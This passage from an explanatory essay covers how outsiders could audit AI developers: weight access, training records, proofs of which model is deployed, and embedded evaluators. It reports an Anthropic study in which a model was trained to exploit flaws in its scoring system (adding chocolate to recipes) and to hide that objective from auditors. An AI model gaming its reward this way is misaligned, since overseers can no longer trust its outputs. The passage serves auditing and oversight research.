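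Goals can also enter a model through choices people make after training. Suppose a developer has 20 equally accurate versions of a model and releases the one that customers use most. After five such rounds, the developer has chosen one of 3.2 million (20⁵) possible sequences of versions for its effect on customers, even though no training step rewarded popularity. A program that generates ten explanations and shows users the most persuasive one has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

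A user could also turn Scientist AI into part of an agent by asking it what someone with a given goal would do, carrying out the answer and feeding the result into the next question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Evidence that a system has no goals would therefore have to cover its training, selection and use, as well as its outputs.

### What outsiders could be given

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only question a model may miss serious faults and often can't explain the ones they find. Auditors who have the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, trace the model's calculations and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. They also need documents and data that the weights do not contain.

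An experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks and colleagues, supports this argument. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then tried to find the model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one team that could only query the model failed. The experiment doesn't show that access to the weights alone would have been enough, because it tested only one model and the training data contained strong clues.

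#### Secure inspection and training records

To reduce the risk of theft, auditors could inspect the weights on the developer's premises, using computers with no outside connection. The developer would have to let them run their own programs, because auditors limited to approved tests can't follow up on unexpected results.

Training records are especially important for checking that a predictor has no goals, because that claim depends on how the developer made the model. Auditors would need the data, the training code and the reasons for keeping or rejecting each version. They could check parts of the record by rerunning the training they describe. Suppose the developer divides the training into 1,000 stages and saves the model after each one. An auditor who reruns 30 stages at random has about a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsified 100 of them, but only a 3% chance if the developer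 falsified one. The reruns would not exactly match the saved models, so the auditor would also have to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

#### Proving which model is in use

An audit is of little use if the developer then runs a different model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the answers of 31 public services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the weights Meta had released. The answers differed statistically for 11 of the services. To make the same comparison for a closed model, an auditor would have to keep a reference copy on secure premises.

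A cryptographic proof can link an answer to a particular model without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, which prevents it from substituting different weights later. For each answer, it then proves that the calculation used the committed weights. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang did this for a model with 13 billion parameters in *zkLLM* (2024). Each proof took just under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with roughly a second for the calculation itself. Later systems are faster, but the leading AI models are much larger, so proving every answer would still be impractical.

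Auditors could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers, chosen after the developer has given them. If the developer used another model for 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. The proofs would not show whether the model was honest.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise covers Scientist AI, but LawZero or a future developer could make the same arrangement.

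Evaluators inside a company could watch how it chooses between versions of a model, which they couldn't learn from auditing the finished weights. They could also run tests with questions the company hadn't seen, so it couldn't have trained the model to pass them. But everyone else would have to trust the evaluators' verdict, as outsiders had to trust the Yang-Mills committee before it released the proof.

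If the company can dismiss the evaluators or stop them from publishing criticism, their silence will be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Like the Yang-Mills committee, they would be easier to trust if someone other than the company appointed them and they published their tests. They should also report any of their requests that the company refused. They would have to keep checking after the audit, because a developer that starts choosing versions by popularity could introduce goals into a model that had none.
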